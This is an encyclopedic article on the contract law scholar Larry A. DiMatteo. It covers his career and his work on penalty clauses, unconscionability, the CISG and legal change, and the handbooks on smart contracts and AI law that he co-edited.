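# Larry A. DiMatteo: contract law scholar and writer on AI and law

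## Education, university posts and editorial work

Larry A. DiMatteo is Huber Hurst Professor of Contract Law and Legal Studies at the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business and an affiliate professor at its law school, the Levin College of Law. For most of his career he wrote on contract theory and the law of international sales. He comes up in discussions of AI law because of a series of handbooks he has co-edited, starting around 2020. The first covered smart contracts, which are computer programs, usually on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), that automatically carry out agreed steps such as a payment when set conditions are met. Whether such code amounts to a contract is a question of contract law, and he and his co-editors went on from it to legal technology, AI and consumer protection. His law school faculty page, *Larry A. DiMatteo*, now lists artificial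 intelligence among his fields of expertise, alongside contracts and jurisprudence.

### From Buffalo to Florida

DiMatteo earned bachelor's degrees in economics and political science from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1979, and a law degree (JD) from Cornell in 1982. Those dates come from *Larry Alan Di Matteo*, his profile on the Warrington College of Business site. The fullest record of his career is *Curriculum Vita*, a 2024 CV on the University of Florida law school's site, which adds that he graduated summa cum laude from Buffalo and magna cum laude from Cornell. Two articles date from his years at Cornell, one on banks and export trading companies and one on the standing of foreign governments in antitrust suits.

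From 1982 to 1984 he practiced commercial and business law at Hodgson Russ, a firm in Buffalo. The CV lists no post between 1984 and 1993, and no publication between 1982 and 1994.

In 1993 he became an assistant professor of business law at the University of Miami's graduate business school. His CV lists thirteen law journal articles from 1994 to 1999 and a first book in 1998. Most of the articles are about contracts, but their subjects also include university honor codes and the failed irrigation policies that the US government imposed on Native Americans in the 1920s. Miami gave him tenure in 1999, but he left the same year for the University of Florida, where he had presented a paper at a research seminar two years before, and started again as an assistant professor. Florida gave him tenure in 2002. He chaired the business school's management department, which includes its legal scholars,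 from 2003 to 2006, and has held the Huber Hurst title since 2005. *Business law professor receives award* (Jones, 2017) also identifies a colleague, Robert Emerson, as Huber Hurst Professor of Business Law.

DiMatteo has a master's (LLM) from Harvard and a doctorate in business and commercial law from Monash University in Australia, but neither his CV nor his Warrington profile dates either degree. A lawyer directory entry, Justia's *Larry Alan Dimatteo*, gives 2002 for the Harvard degree. The entry is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the author's note to DiMatteo (1997), an article in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, which lists only his Cornell JD. An undated author's note at the bookseller Yes24 mentions three books and the Harvard degree but no doctorate. His CV dates his third book to 2001 and his fourth to 2003, which suggests the note was written between those years.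 The doctorate does appear in the University of Florida's *Larry A. DiMatteo named UF’s Teacher-Scholar of the Year* (2012), so he probably finished it between the early 2000s and April 2012, well after he had begun to teach.

His CV gives both 2010 and 2013 as the start of his affiliation with the law school. The later date cannot be right, because the University of Florida already described him as an affiliated professor there in the same April 2012 announcement, so 2010 is the better date.

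### Teaching law in a business school

Law professors in American business schools mostly teach future managers and accountants rather than future lawyers. These students need to know what a contract commits them to and when to call a lawyer. DiMatteo's courses at Warrington include Commercial Law for Accountants and International Business Law. He also teaches Strategic Contracting and Business Lawyering at the law school.

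The field's association, the Academy of Legal Studies in Business, dates from 1924 and has nearly 1,000 members, most of them in business schools, according to its *About the ALSB*. Miller (2008), in *Editor's Corner*, a column in the academy's *American Business Law Journal*, wrote that finance and management colleagues ask whether a JD is a real doctorate and whether law reviews are just edited by students, while law school professors wonder whether business students ever read an actual case. Sprague (2016), in *Editor's Corner*, still described chronic misunderstanding by other business disciplines, though he noted that law had been part of business education since before the modern business school existed. Bird (2016), in *Special Report*, called business law an essential part of the curriculum, going back to the founding of Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

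According to the Academy of Legal Studies in Business' *ALSB History*, law teachers from business schools were meeting their law school counterparts by 1914, before the academy existed, and Nathan Isaacs was one of four professors who began to discuss how the two roles differed. DiMatteo and Samuel Flaks of Harvard Law School later wrote a paper on Isaacs, Jewish law and modern legal theory, which won a 2008 prize from the academy's southeastern branch, according to the University of Florida's *DiMatteo wins Best Paper Award* (2009).

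DiMatteo did most of his editorial work through this association. According to his CV, he reviewed manuscripts for the *American Business Law Journal* from 1996, joined its staff of editors in 2001, was senior articles editor from 2003 to 2005 and was editor-in-chief in 2006. He was also president of the academy's international law section in 2003 and led its southeastern branch in 2006–07.

The Levin College of Law's page still describes him as the journal's editor-in-chief, in the present tense. This is out of date. The post rotates: Boise State University, announcing that one of its own professors had taken it over, explained that board members serve for six years and spend only the last of them as editor-in-chief. DiMatteo's years on the staff, 2001 to 2006, fit that pattern. Warrington calls him the former editor, and the Academy of Legal Studies in Business gives the current one as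 Gerlinde Berger-Walliser of the University of Connecticut. He has kept up a connection with the journal as a reviewer and an author. DiMatteo (2013), in *Fifty Years of Contract Law Scholarship in the American Business Law Journal*, is a history of what the journal had published in his field. (A library catalogue places that article in March 2013, starting at page 105; the CV has 2012 and page 1. The CV is a good guide to the shape of the career but not to every detail in it.)

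The CV is also the only source for DiMatteo's membership of many other editorial and advisory boards, in Melbourne, Warsaw, Rijeka and elsewhere. It lists him on the editorial boards of the Harvard and Columbia law reviews, both from 2023. Students run both journals, and the CV does not describe what a professor's place on the board involves.

### Common law, civil law and the CISG

Much of DiMatteo's writing compares legal systems, usually common law with civil law. Common law, used in England and the United States, relies heavily on decided cases. A lawyer with a contract problem looks for earlier judgments on similar facts and argues that the new case is like or unlike them. Civil law, used in France, Italy and Germany, is based on codes, so the lawyer starts from a numbered article of the civil code and applies it to the facts. The difference is one of degree, since American states also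 have a commercial code and German judges pay close attention to their highest court's decisions. But lawyers in the two systems still approach problems differently, and some of the rules differ too, including those on what a party can recover when the other side breaks a contract.

Suppose a German firm sells a machine to a company in Florida and the machine arrives damaged. Without a treaty, a court would have to use a separate body of rules to choose which country's law applies before it could decide who bears the loss. The 1980 United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) removes much of this work by providing a uniform law for cross-border sales between businesses. If both firms are in countries that have joined, the convention governs how a contract forms, what buyer and seller owe each other, when the risk of damage passes from seller to buyer,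 and what remedies follow a breach. The parties may opt out of all or part of it.

National courts and arbitration panels interpret the convention, and as Brand and Flechtner (1993) observed, there is no single court of final appeal above them. The law can therefore vary between countries even though the text is uniform. A judge in Florida and a judge in Munich may read the same article differently, each following the habits of a different legal family, and neither can overrule the other. The problem suits DiMatteo, who works on both contract theory and comparative law and has been writing about the convention since the 1990s. He has also taught it through moot competitions. His CV lists him as an arbitrator at the Willem C. Vis moot, in which student teams argue an invented CISG dispute, in Vienna in 2010, 2017 and 2018 and at its Hong Kong counterpart in 2016.

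### Appointments abroad and awards

From 2009 to 2012 DiMatteo was a visiting professor at the University of Leicester's law school, funded by Britain's Leverhulme Trust. His lectures there covered empirical methods for contract research and, in 2011, a theory that law develops in cycles, which he had been attributing to Isaacs in presentations elsewhere. In 2012 he went to Bulgaria on a Fulbright award and split his time between the University of Sofia and the legal institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. The CV lists shorter visiting posts in the following years at Warsaw and City University of Hong Kong, then at Turin and Lyon, and a research fellowship at Galway in the fall of 2022.

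DiMatteo won a second Fulbright award, for 2022 at Comenius University in Bratislava, but did not hold the post. The Levin College of Law's *2021 UF Law Faculty Highlights* announced that he would advise on a master's program in law and on making Slovak legal research more international. His CV marks both the award and its $16,000 grant as cancelled because of Covid, while the Warrington profile still lists the award among his honors without mentioning the cancellation. The 2021 notice also mentions his appointment as a "Fulbright Specialist" until August 2025, which made him eligible for short projects that foreign institutions propose but was not itself a placement.

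The latest entries on DiMatteo's Warrington College of Business profile are a visiting scholarship at Oxford in 2026 and a Fulbright Distinguished Professor Chair for 2027. The profile doesn't list the chair's host university or country.

DiMatteo's main honor at the University of Florida is its Teacher-Scholar of the Year award, which he won for 2011–12. The university has given the $5,000 award since 1960 and calls it its oldest and most prestigious faculty award. The committee looks for distinction in both teaching and scholarship, and winners come from across the university. The University of Florida's *Award Winners* includes a classicist and an agronomist among recent winners and lists DiMatteo under Management, not Law. A year later he was one of fourteen professors to receive a faculty achievement award from the Southeastern Conference, a university athletic league, according to the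 University of Florida's *SEC recognizes UF professor for research, scholarship* (2013). That award requires a record of extraordinary teaching and a national or international reputation for research.

The CV is the only source for several other honors, including three Hoeber awards for best article in the academy's two journals (2001, 2007 and 2012), the academy's senior scholar award for 2013, and a senior scholar prize that the southeastern branch set up in DiMatteo's name in 2010. The CV also lists three graduate teaching awards from the business school, and Alsup (2019) confirms the last of these in *Three honored with Warrington’s teaching awards*.

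### How much he has published

The official pages give different counts of DiMatteo's publications. Warrington's profile gives some 160 publications, 20 of them books, while the law school's page gives over 170 publications and 18 books. The author's note on the bookseller Alibris's page, *Larry A DiMatteo*, gives more than 160 publications and 18 books.

The CV is the only one of these that can be checked, because it lists each item. Its total of 170 consists of 20 books, 83 law journal articles, 22 shorter journal pieces, 44 book chapters and one case study. The count is generous, since it includes six book reviews, a foreword, an article that he had only submitted at the time, and a chapter marked "delayed". The difference in the number of books may be due to timing. Two of the CV's twenty, a handbook on the law of NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) and a volume on the governance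 of technology, are dated 2024 there but 2025 and 2026 on the Warrington profile. If the profile's dates are right, eighteen of the books were in print at the end of 2024 and all twenty are now.

According to his CV, his work has also been cited more than 2,000 times, including in more than a dozen court cases, five of them in federal courts and one in a state supreme court. The CV does not list the cases.

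DiMatteo's CV lists twenty books, five of them with him as sole author. The others are edited collections or have co-authors. In February 2019, Alsup counted 120 publications and 12 books, including the smart contracts handbook, which was just being published. Nine of the CV's books date from 2020 or later, and seven of those nine are about technology.

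## Four lines of work in contract and international sales law

Before the technology handbooks, DiMatteo wrote on subjects including patents, world trade rules and limited liability companies. But he kept returning to a few questions about contracts: when courts should refuse to enforce agreements, how courts in many countries can apply one sales law consistently, and how contract law changes over time.

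### Penalty clauses

Common law courts enforce a contract term that fixes the damages for breach in advance (a liquidated damages clause) unless it amounts to a penalty. In the United States, according to Baffi (2024) in *Efficient Penalty Causes with Debiasing*, the clause is valid if the loss was difficult to estimate when the parties signed and the sum is a reasonable estimate of it. Otherwise the clause is void, and the injured party has to prove its actual loss. DiMatteo (2001), in *A Theory of Efficient Penalty*, argues for abolishing this whole body of law.

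One of his examples is a 1998 case from North Carolina. A contractor agreed to repair and repaint a water tank for the city of Durham for $563,030. It also agreed to pay $700 for each day of delay until the work was substantially complete, and $300 a day from then until final acceptance. The delay charges came to $502,600. The court made the city prove that the daily rates were a reasonable estimate of its losses, and the city failed. DiMatteo objects that a party who wants to escape a term it agreed to should have to show why.

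The main economic argument for the rule is that penalties prevent useful breaches. In DiMatteo's example, a seller agrees to charge $1,000 for a good that costs $800 to produce and deliver. The market price then rises to $1,200, and someone else offers $1,201. The seller can break the contract, pay the first buyer $200 to cover the extra cost of buying elsewhere, and still make $1 more than by honoring it. Economists call this an efficient breach because the first buyer is no worse off.

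Suppose the buyer had agreed to pay $1,050 in return for a clause requiring the seller to pay $200 on breach. If a court will enforce the clause, the seller gains from breaking the contract only when an offer exceeds $1,250, so the $1,201 deal never happens.

DiMatteo replies that the buyer also loses money if a court strikes down the clause. At a market price of $1,200, the buyer's provable loss is $150. The buyer collects that, buys elsewhere and has spent $1,050 in all, including $50 for protection that the court has taken away. The seller keeps the $50. DiMatteo calls this a reverse penalty. (He uses an offer of $1,251 here, but his sums work only at $1,201.) The idea that the clause is insurance the buyer pays for comes from Goetz and Scott's *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977). They also pointed out that courts refuse to enforce penalties even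 when the evidence shows a fair and voluntary bargain.

He also argues that an enforceable penalty need not block the efficient breach, because the parties can renegotiate. The buyer would gain $150 from delivery, so it should accept slightly more than that to release the seller. This is right in principle, but bargaining must cost less than the gain the parties would share, which is only a dollar in his example. His better argument is that ordinary damages usually leave out legal fees, inconvenience and the cost of finding a new trading partner. A sum that looks like a penalty may therefore be closer to the real loss than a court's award.

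DiMatteo concedes that some penalties are simply punitive. If the market price falls to $900, a seller who fails to deliver probably did not choose to, yet the buyer saves $150 by buying elsewhere and also collects the $200 penalty. He also concedes that courts may be unable to tell efficient penalties from inefficient ones. He concludes that courts should presume the clause valid, void it only when it is unconscionable, and where possible reduce an excessive sum instead of striking it out. Several civil law systems already had similar rules. French judges could adjust a sum that was manifestly excessive or too low, and Swiss law made a penalty payable even if the breach had caused no loss.

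Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris had defended the rule on different grounds in 1978. They argued that a party who would collect more from a breach than from performance has a reason to provoke one, so the other side has to spend money guarding against it. DiMatteo answers that such a party also needs an opportunity to provoke a breach undetected, which he thinks is rare in commercial dealings, and that courts already punish bad faith. Neither side offers figures on how often this happens.

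DiMatteo developed a short section on psychology in the 2001 article into a separate argument. For example, a company that has recently suffered from a supplier's breach may overestimate the chance of another, and a generous clause can reassure it enough to sign. He returned to the subject in a 2006 article, "Penalties as Rational Response to Bargaining Irrationality". In *Behavioural Case for Contractual Penalties under the Common Law* (2015), he argues that penalties can push parties toward more rational decisions, because agreeing to one signals reliability and puts the risk on whoever can insure against it most efficiently. He finds the civil law rule superior.

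Psychology can also support the existing law, because people who are too confident that they will perform will agree too readily to pay a large sum if they don't. DiMatteo acknowledged in 2001 that similar research by Robert Hillman of Cornell could be used this way. His proposal also differs from the civil law rule he admires. A civil law judge can cut a penalty because the amount is excessive, while an American court asked to find a term unconscionable usually examines how the parties came to agree on it.

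In November 2015 the UK Supreme Court reconsidered the English rule on penalties in two cases it decided together, *Cavendish* and *ParkingEye*. The court declined to abolish the rule but narrowed it. A clause is now a penalty only if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, and that interest can go beyond compensation. In *ParkingEye*, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing from the overstay. This gave DiMatteo part of what he wanted in 2001, when he asked why parties shouldn't be free to create an incentive to perform. He responded in 2016 with an article offering "an American view" of the two cases. His University of Florida CV lists later articles, including one from 2022 asking whether the divide between civil and common law on penalties is "a thing of the past"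 and one from 2023 subtitled "Convergence Through Elimination". Judging by the titles, he had moved from proposing abolition to asking how close the courts had come to it.

### What courts do with unconscionability

DiMatteo's proposal depends heavily on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain. Courts distinguish procedural unfairness in how the deal came about, such as hidden terms or the lack of any real choice, from substantive unfairness in the terms themselves. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial statute that American states have enacted, lets judges strike out or limit unconscionable terms but doesn't define "unconscionable". DiMatteo and Rich (2006), in *A Consent Theory of Unconscionability*, tried to work out from the cases what the word means in practice. Bruce Rich was a doctoral candidate in DiMatteo's department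 at the time.

They found 187 federal decisions on Westlaw from 1968 to 1980 and from 1991 to 2003. They dropped 39, most of which mentioned unconscionability only in passing, and analyzed the other 148. Two people independently coded each case for seventeen features, such as whether the party was a consumer or a merchant, whether the contract was a standard form, and whether the disputed term was negotiated or conspicuous. The two coders agreed 93.2% of the time. The courts found unconscionability in 56 cases.

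| Feature of the case | Cases | Found unconscionable |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 148 | 56 (38%) |
| Claim by a consumer | 98 | 48 (49%) |
| Claim by a merchant | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Standard form contract | 105 | 45 (43%) |
| Term negotiated or conspicuous | 36 | 8 (22%) |
| Party had a lawyer before signing | 8 | 0 |
| Excessive price or undue profit | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Party unsophisticated, uneducated or poor | 26 | 22 (85%) |

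Of the 56 successful claims, 40 involved both kinds of unfairness, 15 only unfair terms and one only an unfair process, so unfair terms could be enough by themselves. The success rate rose from 34% in the first period to 41% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of cases about something other than the sale of goods rose more, from 54% to 85%, although the provision belongs to the part of the code that deals with sales.

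DiMatteo and Rich then ran a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The odds of a finding of unconscionability were about 94 times higher if the contract was grossly one-sided, 5.4 times higher for consumers than for merchants, and 1.9 times higher for unsophisticated parties. The first figure probably overstates the effect, because the coders took the facts from the judge's own opinion, and a judge who is about to strike down a contract is likely to describe it as one-sided.

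From these results DiMatteo and Rich built a theory about consent. They argue that a signature shows only apparent consent, and that courts look for evidence of whether the consent was real. Negotiation, clear presentation and legal advice suggest that it was, while poverty or lack of education raises doubts. The simple counts in the table fit this theory fairly well, but the regression gives it little support. The effect of a negotiated or conspicuous term was no longer significant once the other features were included, and its sign was positive, the opposite of what they had predicted. They nevertheless wrote that the signs confirmed their hypotheses. They also left legal advice out of the model. There is firmer evidence that judges respond to unfair terms, which DiMatteo and Rich partly accept when they describe the law as consent plus paternalism.

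*Demystifying Unconscionability*, a later study of 463 federal and state cases from 2013 to 2017, supports the simpler reading. It found that courts applied the doctrine very predictably, and more simply than a two-part test would suggest.

Under DiMatteo's plan for penalty clauses, courts could reject a penalty only as unconscionable. Merchants won only eight of their fifty unconscionability claims in this sample, so nearly all penalties between businesses would stand, which he would probably welcome. But he also wanted judges to rewrite excessive clauses instead of voiding them, and the courts rewrote the clause in only four of the 56 successful cases.

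### Fifteen years of decisions on the CISG

American judges disagree about unconscionability even though they apply much the same statute in much the same legal culture. The CISG, the UN convention on cross-border sales, has to work across many more courts and several legal traditions, and 62 countries had joined it by 2003. *The Interpretive Turn in International Sales Law* (DiMatteo, Dhooge and colleagues, 2004) reviewed how national courts and arbitration panels had interpreted the convention since it came into force in 1988.

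The five authors, all from American universities, went through the treaty by subject, from contract formation to the duties of buyers and sellers and the consequences of breach. They drew on three public collections of decisions. Their review runs to more than 140 pages but is selective, because the number of reported cases was growing, especially in countries like Germany, and English translations were not always available. The decisions also clustered around a few issues, such as how soon a buyer must report a defect. The five also wrote a book on the case law, *International Sales Law*.

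They assessed the courts on how judges reasoned and how far results agreed. The convention requires courts to consider its international character and the need for uniformity, so judges should look first to its own principles and to foreign decisions, and turn to domestic law only as a last resort. Specialists call the tendency to read domestic rules into the text the homeward trend. On results, the authors rejected strict uniformity as unrealistic and asked whether the convention had achieved enough uniformity to make trade easier.

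The rule that a buyer must notify the seller of defects within a "reasonable time" shows both the problem and a possible solution. A Swiss court observed that lawyers in the German tradition expect notice at once, while American, English and Dutch law may allow several months. It settled on about a month as a compromise, adjustable to the facts. An Italian court consulted German and Swiss law and held that 23 days was too long when the defect was obvious. Both courts took foreign law seriously, as the authors wanted, but the outcome for a buyer who waited three weeks might still have depended on which court heard the case.

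American courts have split more openly over the parol evidence rule, under which a party generally can't use earlier conversations to contradict a written contract. The convention has no such rule and lets parties prove a contract by any means, including witnesses. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied the Texas version of the rule anyway, without looking at any foreign cases. In 1998 another held that the convention displaced the domestic rule, and cited foreign decisions and scholarship in support. The authors' model of good practice is an Italian court that referred to some forty foreign decisions and arbitral awards in deciding who bears the burden of proof when goods are defective.

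DiMatteo and colleagues placed most decisions between the extremes and concluded that the remaining disagreement was acceptable. They compared the convention to the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states also interpret differently without anyone abandoning it. This position is reasonable, but they didn't count how many decisions fall into each group, so "most" is their judgment. Their relaxed standard also makes it easier to show that the convention succeeded. Robert Scott, a critic of the code whom they cite, argues that drafters who need every state to agree end up with vague rules and unpredictable results, an objection that applies at least as strongly to a treaty.

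In 1997, DiMatteo wrote that foreign decisions should work as an "informal supranational stare decisis" (stare decisis is the doctrine that courts must follow precedent). Franco Ferrari, a specialist in the convention, replied that uniform decisions can be uniformly wrong, and that a worldwide system of precedent ignores how national courts are organized. In a footnote in the article, DiMatteo answered that he had meant persuasive rather than binding authority, but admitted that he had chosen the phrase badly.

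### Nathan Isaacs's cycles and Karl Llewellyn

DiMatteo and his co-authors called the convention a living code that courts keep adjusting to new cases and trade practices. Scholars have disagreed about whether legal change has a direction. The nineteenth-century English jurist Henry Maine thought law progressed from status, where people's rights depend on their position in a family or social order, to contract, where they choose their own obligations. Nathan Isaacs, the business law professor whose work DiMatteo and Samuel Flaks studied, rejected this in 1917. According to DiMatteo and Morant's *Contracts in Context and Contracts as Context* (2010), Isaacs held that the common law swings back and forth between the two.

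The cycle starts with standardized relationships, in which the law attaches fixed duties to a role such as master or servant. In the next period, people negotiate their own terms, and courts mostly enforce what they agree. Maine's account ends there, but in Isaacs's the law returns to standardized relationships and can then move back toward individual bargaining. Fire insurance illustrates this return. Insurers once wrote their own policies, but by Isaacs's time several American states had prescribed a standard one, so buying insurance meant entering a relationship whose terms were already set.

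DiMatteo and Flaks's "Beyond Rules" (2010) uses Isaacs's life and work to examine a conservative strand of legal realism. The realists were American scholars, most prominent in the 1930s, who studied how courts decide cases and doubted that formal rules explain the results. DiMatteo returned to legal change in "Unframing Legal Reasoning" (2018), whose subtitle, "Recurrent and Epochal Change", refers to change that recurs and change that begins a new era.

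DiMatteo and Morant described contract law in 2010 as moving away from one general law based on freedom of contract and toward specialized bodies of law based on status. One of their examples is the US credit card act of 2009, which limited when lenders could raise interest rates on existing balances. In Isaacs's terms, this shift is a swing back toward status. But they also wrote that the tension between formal rules and context is constant, whatever a period is called. If both are always present, the cycle is a change in which one gets more emphasis. The cycle is also hard to test, because almost any reform fits a theory of movement in both directions unless the theory also predicts when the direction will change.

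DiMatteo wrote the chapter on Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, for the collection *Scholars of Commercial Law*. Llewellyn was the chief reporter for the Uniform Commercial Code and the main drafter of its sales article, which contains the section on unconscionability. DiMatteo and Rich thought he had given courts a mandate to police contracts but not the means to do it, and they asked whether forty years of decisions had supplied any. They did not credit him with the idea of unconscionability, which English courts had used by 1750.

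DiMatteo and Morant came closest to stating a method that covers all this work. They argued that no single theory explains contract law, and that judges can't interpret an agreement properly without considering the circumstances in which people made it. DiMatteo applied much the same idea to penalties when he asked whether the parties had actually negotiated the clause, and to the CISG when he and his co-authors looked at the customs of a trade. Comparison between legal systems is central to the work on penalties and the CISG, but the unconscionability study uses only American cases. That study is the only one of the four to test its argument statistically.

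## Smart contracts and the work with Cristina Poncibò and Michel Cannarsa

DiMatteo occasionally wrote about technology before he took up smart contracts. His University of Florida CV lists a 1996 article, "The Downside of Technology", on "human factors" liability, where "human factors" means how people work with machines. In 2002 he wrote about internet trade and business method patents, which protect a way of doing business rather than a device. In 2007 he and Robert Thomas wrote about harmonizing the law on these patents and on software patents by "Following Europe's Lead", the subtitle of their work.

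DiMatteo moved closer to his own field, contract law, with his work on the sharing economy, in which platforms like Uber and Airbnb connect people who offer rides or rooms with people who want them. In October 2015 he spoke about its rise in the United States at a workshop of the University of Münster and the European Commission. His chapter on regulating it came out in 2016 in *Digital Revolution*, a collection on the challenges for contract law.

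He then held visiting posts at Turin in 2017–18 and at Lyon Catholic University in 2018. In April 2017 he was still lecturing in Turin on a traditional subject, the law that excuses a party from performing a contract. The first talk on smart contracts in his CV dates from May 2018, at a conference that the universities of Florida, Turin and Lyon organized together in Lyon. The program, UCLy's *Impact of technology on international contract law*, has him and Cristina Poncibò speaking jointly on self-enforcement and self-help remedies. (It prints the year as 2017, but it opens on Friday, May 4, which was a Friday in 2018.)

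The conference papers grew into a book, *The Cambridge Handbook of Smart Contracts, Blockchain Technology and Digital Platforms*. In its preface, DiMatteo, Cannarsa and Poncibò describe the conference but do not explain why DiMatteo changed subject. The order of events suggests that European colleagues drew him to the subject, but it does not show that this was the only cause.

Michel Cannarsa gave a talk on smart contracts in Hull in March 2017, more than a year before DiMatteo gave his first on the topic. The two already knew each other's work on other subjects. Both had published on penalty clauses in the same 2015 volume of the *European Review of Private Law*, and Cannarsa had written the product liability chapter for a 2016 handbook on international sales that DiMatteo co-edited.

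### Two European co-editors

Cannarsa is professor of private law at Lyon Catholic University (UCLy) and has been dean of its law faculty since 2014. According to his UCLy profile, *Michel Cannarsa*, he wrote his doctorate on liability for defective products, and much of his work on AI builds on that subject. He has written on civil liability for harm involving AI and on the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and in 2023 he co-edited a French collection on AI and business law.

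Poncibò is professor of comparative private law at the University of Turin, where she works on comparative contract law and market regulation. She wrote a chapter, "Regulating Hypersuasion", for the 2025 *Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*. Hypersuasion is persuasion by AI that adapts its message to each person. In *Book Review* (2025), Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, cites her chapter on recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next. He recommends the handbook to lawyers and regulators as an outstanding resource.

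DiMatteo has edited five books on technology with one or both of them:

| Book | Year | Edited with |
|---|---|---|
| *Smart Contracts, Blockchain Technology and Digital Platforms* | 2020 | Cannarsa, Poncibò |
| *Lawyering in the Digital Age* | 2021 | Cannarsa and four others |
| *Artificial Intelligence: Global Perspectives on Law and Ethics* | 2022 | Poncibò, Cannarsa |
| *AI and Consumer Law* | 2024 | Poncibò, Geraint Howells |
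| *Research Handbook on the Metaverse and Law* | 2024 | Cannarsa |

The three also edited a special issue of the *European Review of Private Law* from the Lyon conference. It contains DiMatteo and Poncibò's article on remedies. DiMatteo's CV and the printed article both give the date as 2019, but the article is in volume 26, and UCLy dates that issue to 2018. The journal received the final text in September 2018.

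### When code is a contract

In 2019 DiMatteo published "Smart Contracts: Are They Contracts and Are They Smart?" in a law journal at Sciences Po in Paris. DiMatteo, Cannarsa and Poncibò take up both questions in *Smart Contracts and Contract Law*, the opening chapter of the 2020 handbook. They think that some smart contracts are contracts and others are not. They also side with writers who call smart contracts dumb, because the code can handle simple transfers of money or title but not a duty to renegotiate when circumstances change.

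A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that a program will hold the price and release it when a trusted data feed (an oracle) reports delivery. They have agreed on terms and asked a programmer instead of a lawyer to write them down, so the editors would treat the code like a written contract. In a more complicated deal, the code carries out only one part of an agreement the parties made in words.

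The editors compare this with the early internet, when lawyers argued over whether online contracts needed special rules. The old rules on offer and acceptance still worked, and legislatures mostly had to update formalities, for example by accepting electronic records as writing. Automation raises the harder question of whether a person meant to be bound by what the program did, which the editors mention but don't resolve.

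Mistakes in a smart contract are hard to correct once the code is on a blockchain. If a programmer enters the wrong price, the program will still charge it. In *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies*, DiMatteo and Poncibò discuss a proposal by the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for a doctrine of coding error, modeled on the rule that lets courts fix clerical errors in written contracts. They also suggest that performance neither party intended could count as a breach, and that courts might recognize a claim for negligent coding. A judge who can't read the program would need an expert to translate it, and the translation could also be wrong.

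Illegality is simpler in principle, because a term that the law refuses to enforce does not become valid when someone puts it into code. But the code will run anyway, so a program can collect an unlawful rate of interest, and the borrower then has to ask a court for the money back.

Smart contracts reverse the usual order of events in a contract dispute. Ordinarily one side fails to perform and the other sues for breach, but with a smart contract the lawsuit comes after performance, and there may have been no breach. DiMatteo and colleagues expect courts to rely more on restitution, which returns what a party has handed over, and on disgorgement, which takes away a profit. They suggest that contract law may need new rules for performance that matches the code but should not stand. The law made a similar adjustment when it began to let a party sue before performance was due if the other side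 had announced that it would not perform.

They think civil law courts are more likely than common law courts to reopen a completed deal because circumstances have changed, since the common law has no general doctrine of hardship. An ordinary breach is also still possible when code carries out the contract. A company with ten years of payments to make is unlikely to deposit all the money at the start, and the program cannot make a payment if the account is empty.

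### Why automatic performance is self-help

In law, self-help means lawful steps people take to prevent or remedy a wrong without going to court. A buyer who withholds payment for defective goods is using self-help, and so is a lender who repossesses a car. A seller who can't withhold or repossess anything has to sue, win, and then have officials enforce the judgment. A smart contract collects the money without a lawsuit or officials, so a buyer who had a good reason not to pay must go to court to recover it.

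In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017), Max Raskin calls this preemptive self-help, because the parties set it up before anything goes wrong. He argues that courts and legislatures should not discourage it, although they may need to police some unconscionable cases. Barbara Pasa and DiMatteo also treat smart contracts as self-help remedies in *Observations on the Impact of Technology on Contract Law*, a later chapter of the handbook.

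In his part of the remedies article, DiMatteo compares self-enforcement to specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Common law courts usually award money instead and order performance only when money would be inadequate. Self-enforcing code therefore makes routine a remedy that those courts treat as exceptional. He also compares disabling a product remotely to an injunction, which a person would normally have to get from a judge.

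The comparison matters most when the code controls something physical. A 2019 post on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog gives the examples of residents locked out of their homes and leased cars that won't start. Most European legal systems allow some self-help, but under different conditions. German law generally prohibits it, and parties often can't waive the prohibition by agreement. The same automated lockout may therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

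The article is closely connected to DiMatteo's earlier work on penalty clauses, although he and Poncibò do not discuss them in it. In 2001 he wanted courts to presume such clauses valid and make the party resisting payment show why it should not pay. A program that automatically deducts a charge for late delivery has nearly that effect, because the party that paid has to sue to get the money back, even where the clause is void.

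### An asset that two people own

The article's main example comes from Poncibò's half. A smart contract transfers an asset from one person to another, and a court later finds that the transfer was invalid because of fraud, duress or some other defect. The asset still legally belongs to the first person, but the blockchain lists the second as its owner. The court cannot order the record corrected, as it might with a land registry, so it has to order the second person to transfer the asset back on the blockchain.

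The example shows why a ledger entry can't settle who is entitled to an asset. But the order can be enforced only if the court can identify the second owner and has some power over that person. Blockchain users may be pseudonymous and live in another country, as DiMatteo and Poncibò acknowledge, so a victim could win the case and never recover the asset.

For this reason Poncibò looks at measures that the parties or the blockchain community can use themselves. Some are set up in advance, such as a term that lets a party leave the deal at a fixed loss. Others apply afterward, such as damage to a trader's reputation, though the trader can often return under a new pseudonym. One of her examples is the DAO, an investment fund run through smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A hacker exploited the fund's own rules to take 3.6 million units of the currency ether, worth about $50 million.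 The community responded with a hard fork, a change to the shared software that undid the theft.

The hard fork provided a remedy without a court, which supports the view that blockchain communities can govern themselves. But it also overrode a record that was supposed to be permanent. On the strictest view of code as law, the hacker had done nothing wrong, though most of the community evidently disagreed.

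### Can code replace contract law?

The idea of "contracting without the state" goes back to the libertarian hope that blockchains could replace banks, courts and other intermediaries. There is also a practical argument for it, since courts are slow and expensive, and suing a stranger abroad over a small sum is rarely worthwhile. *Smart Contracts as the (new) Power of the Powerless*, an article in the same special issue, applies this argument to consumers, who often have rights that cost too much to enforce. A program that pays compensation automatically could be worth more to them than a right to sue.

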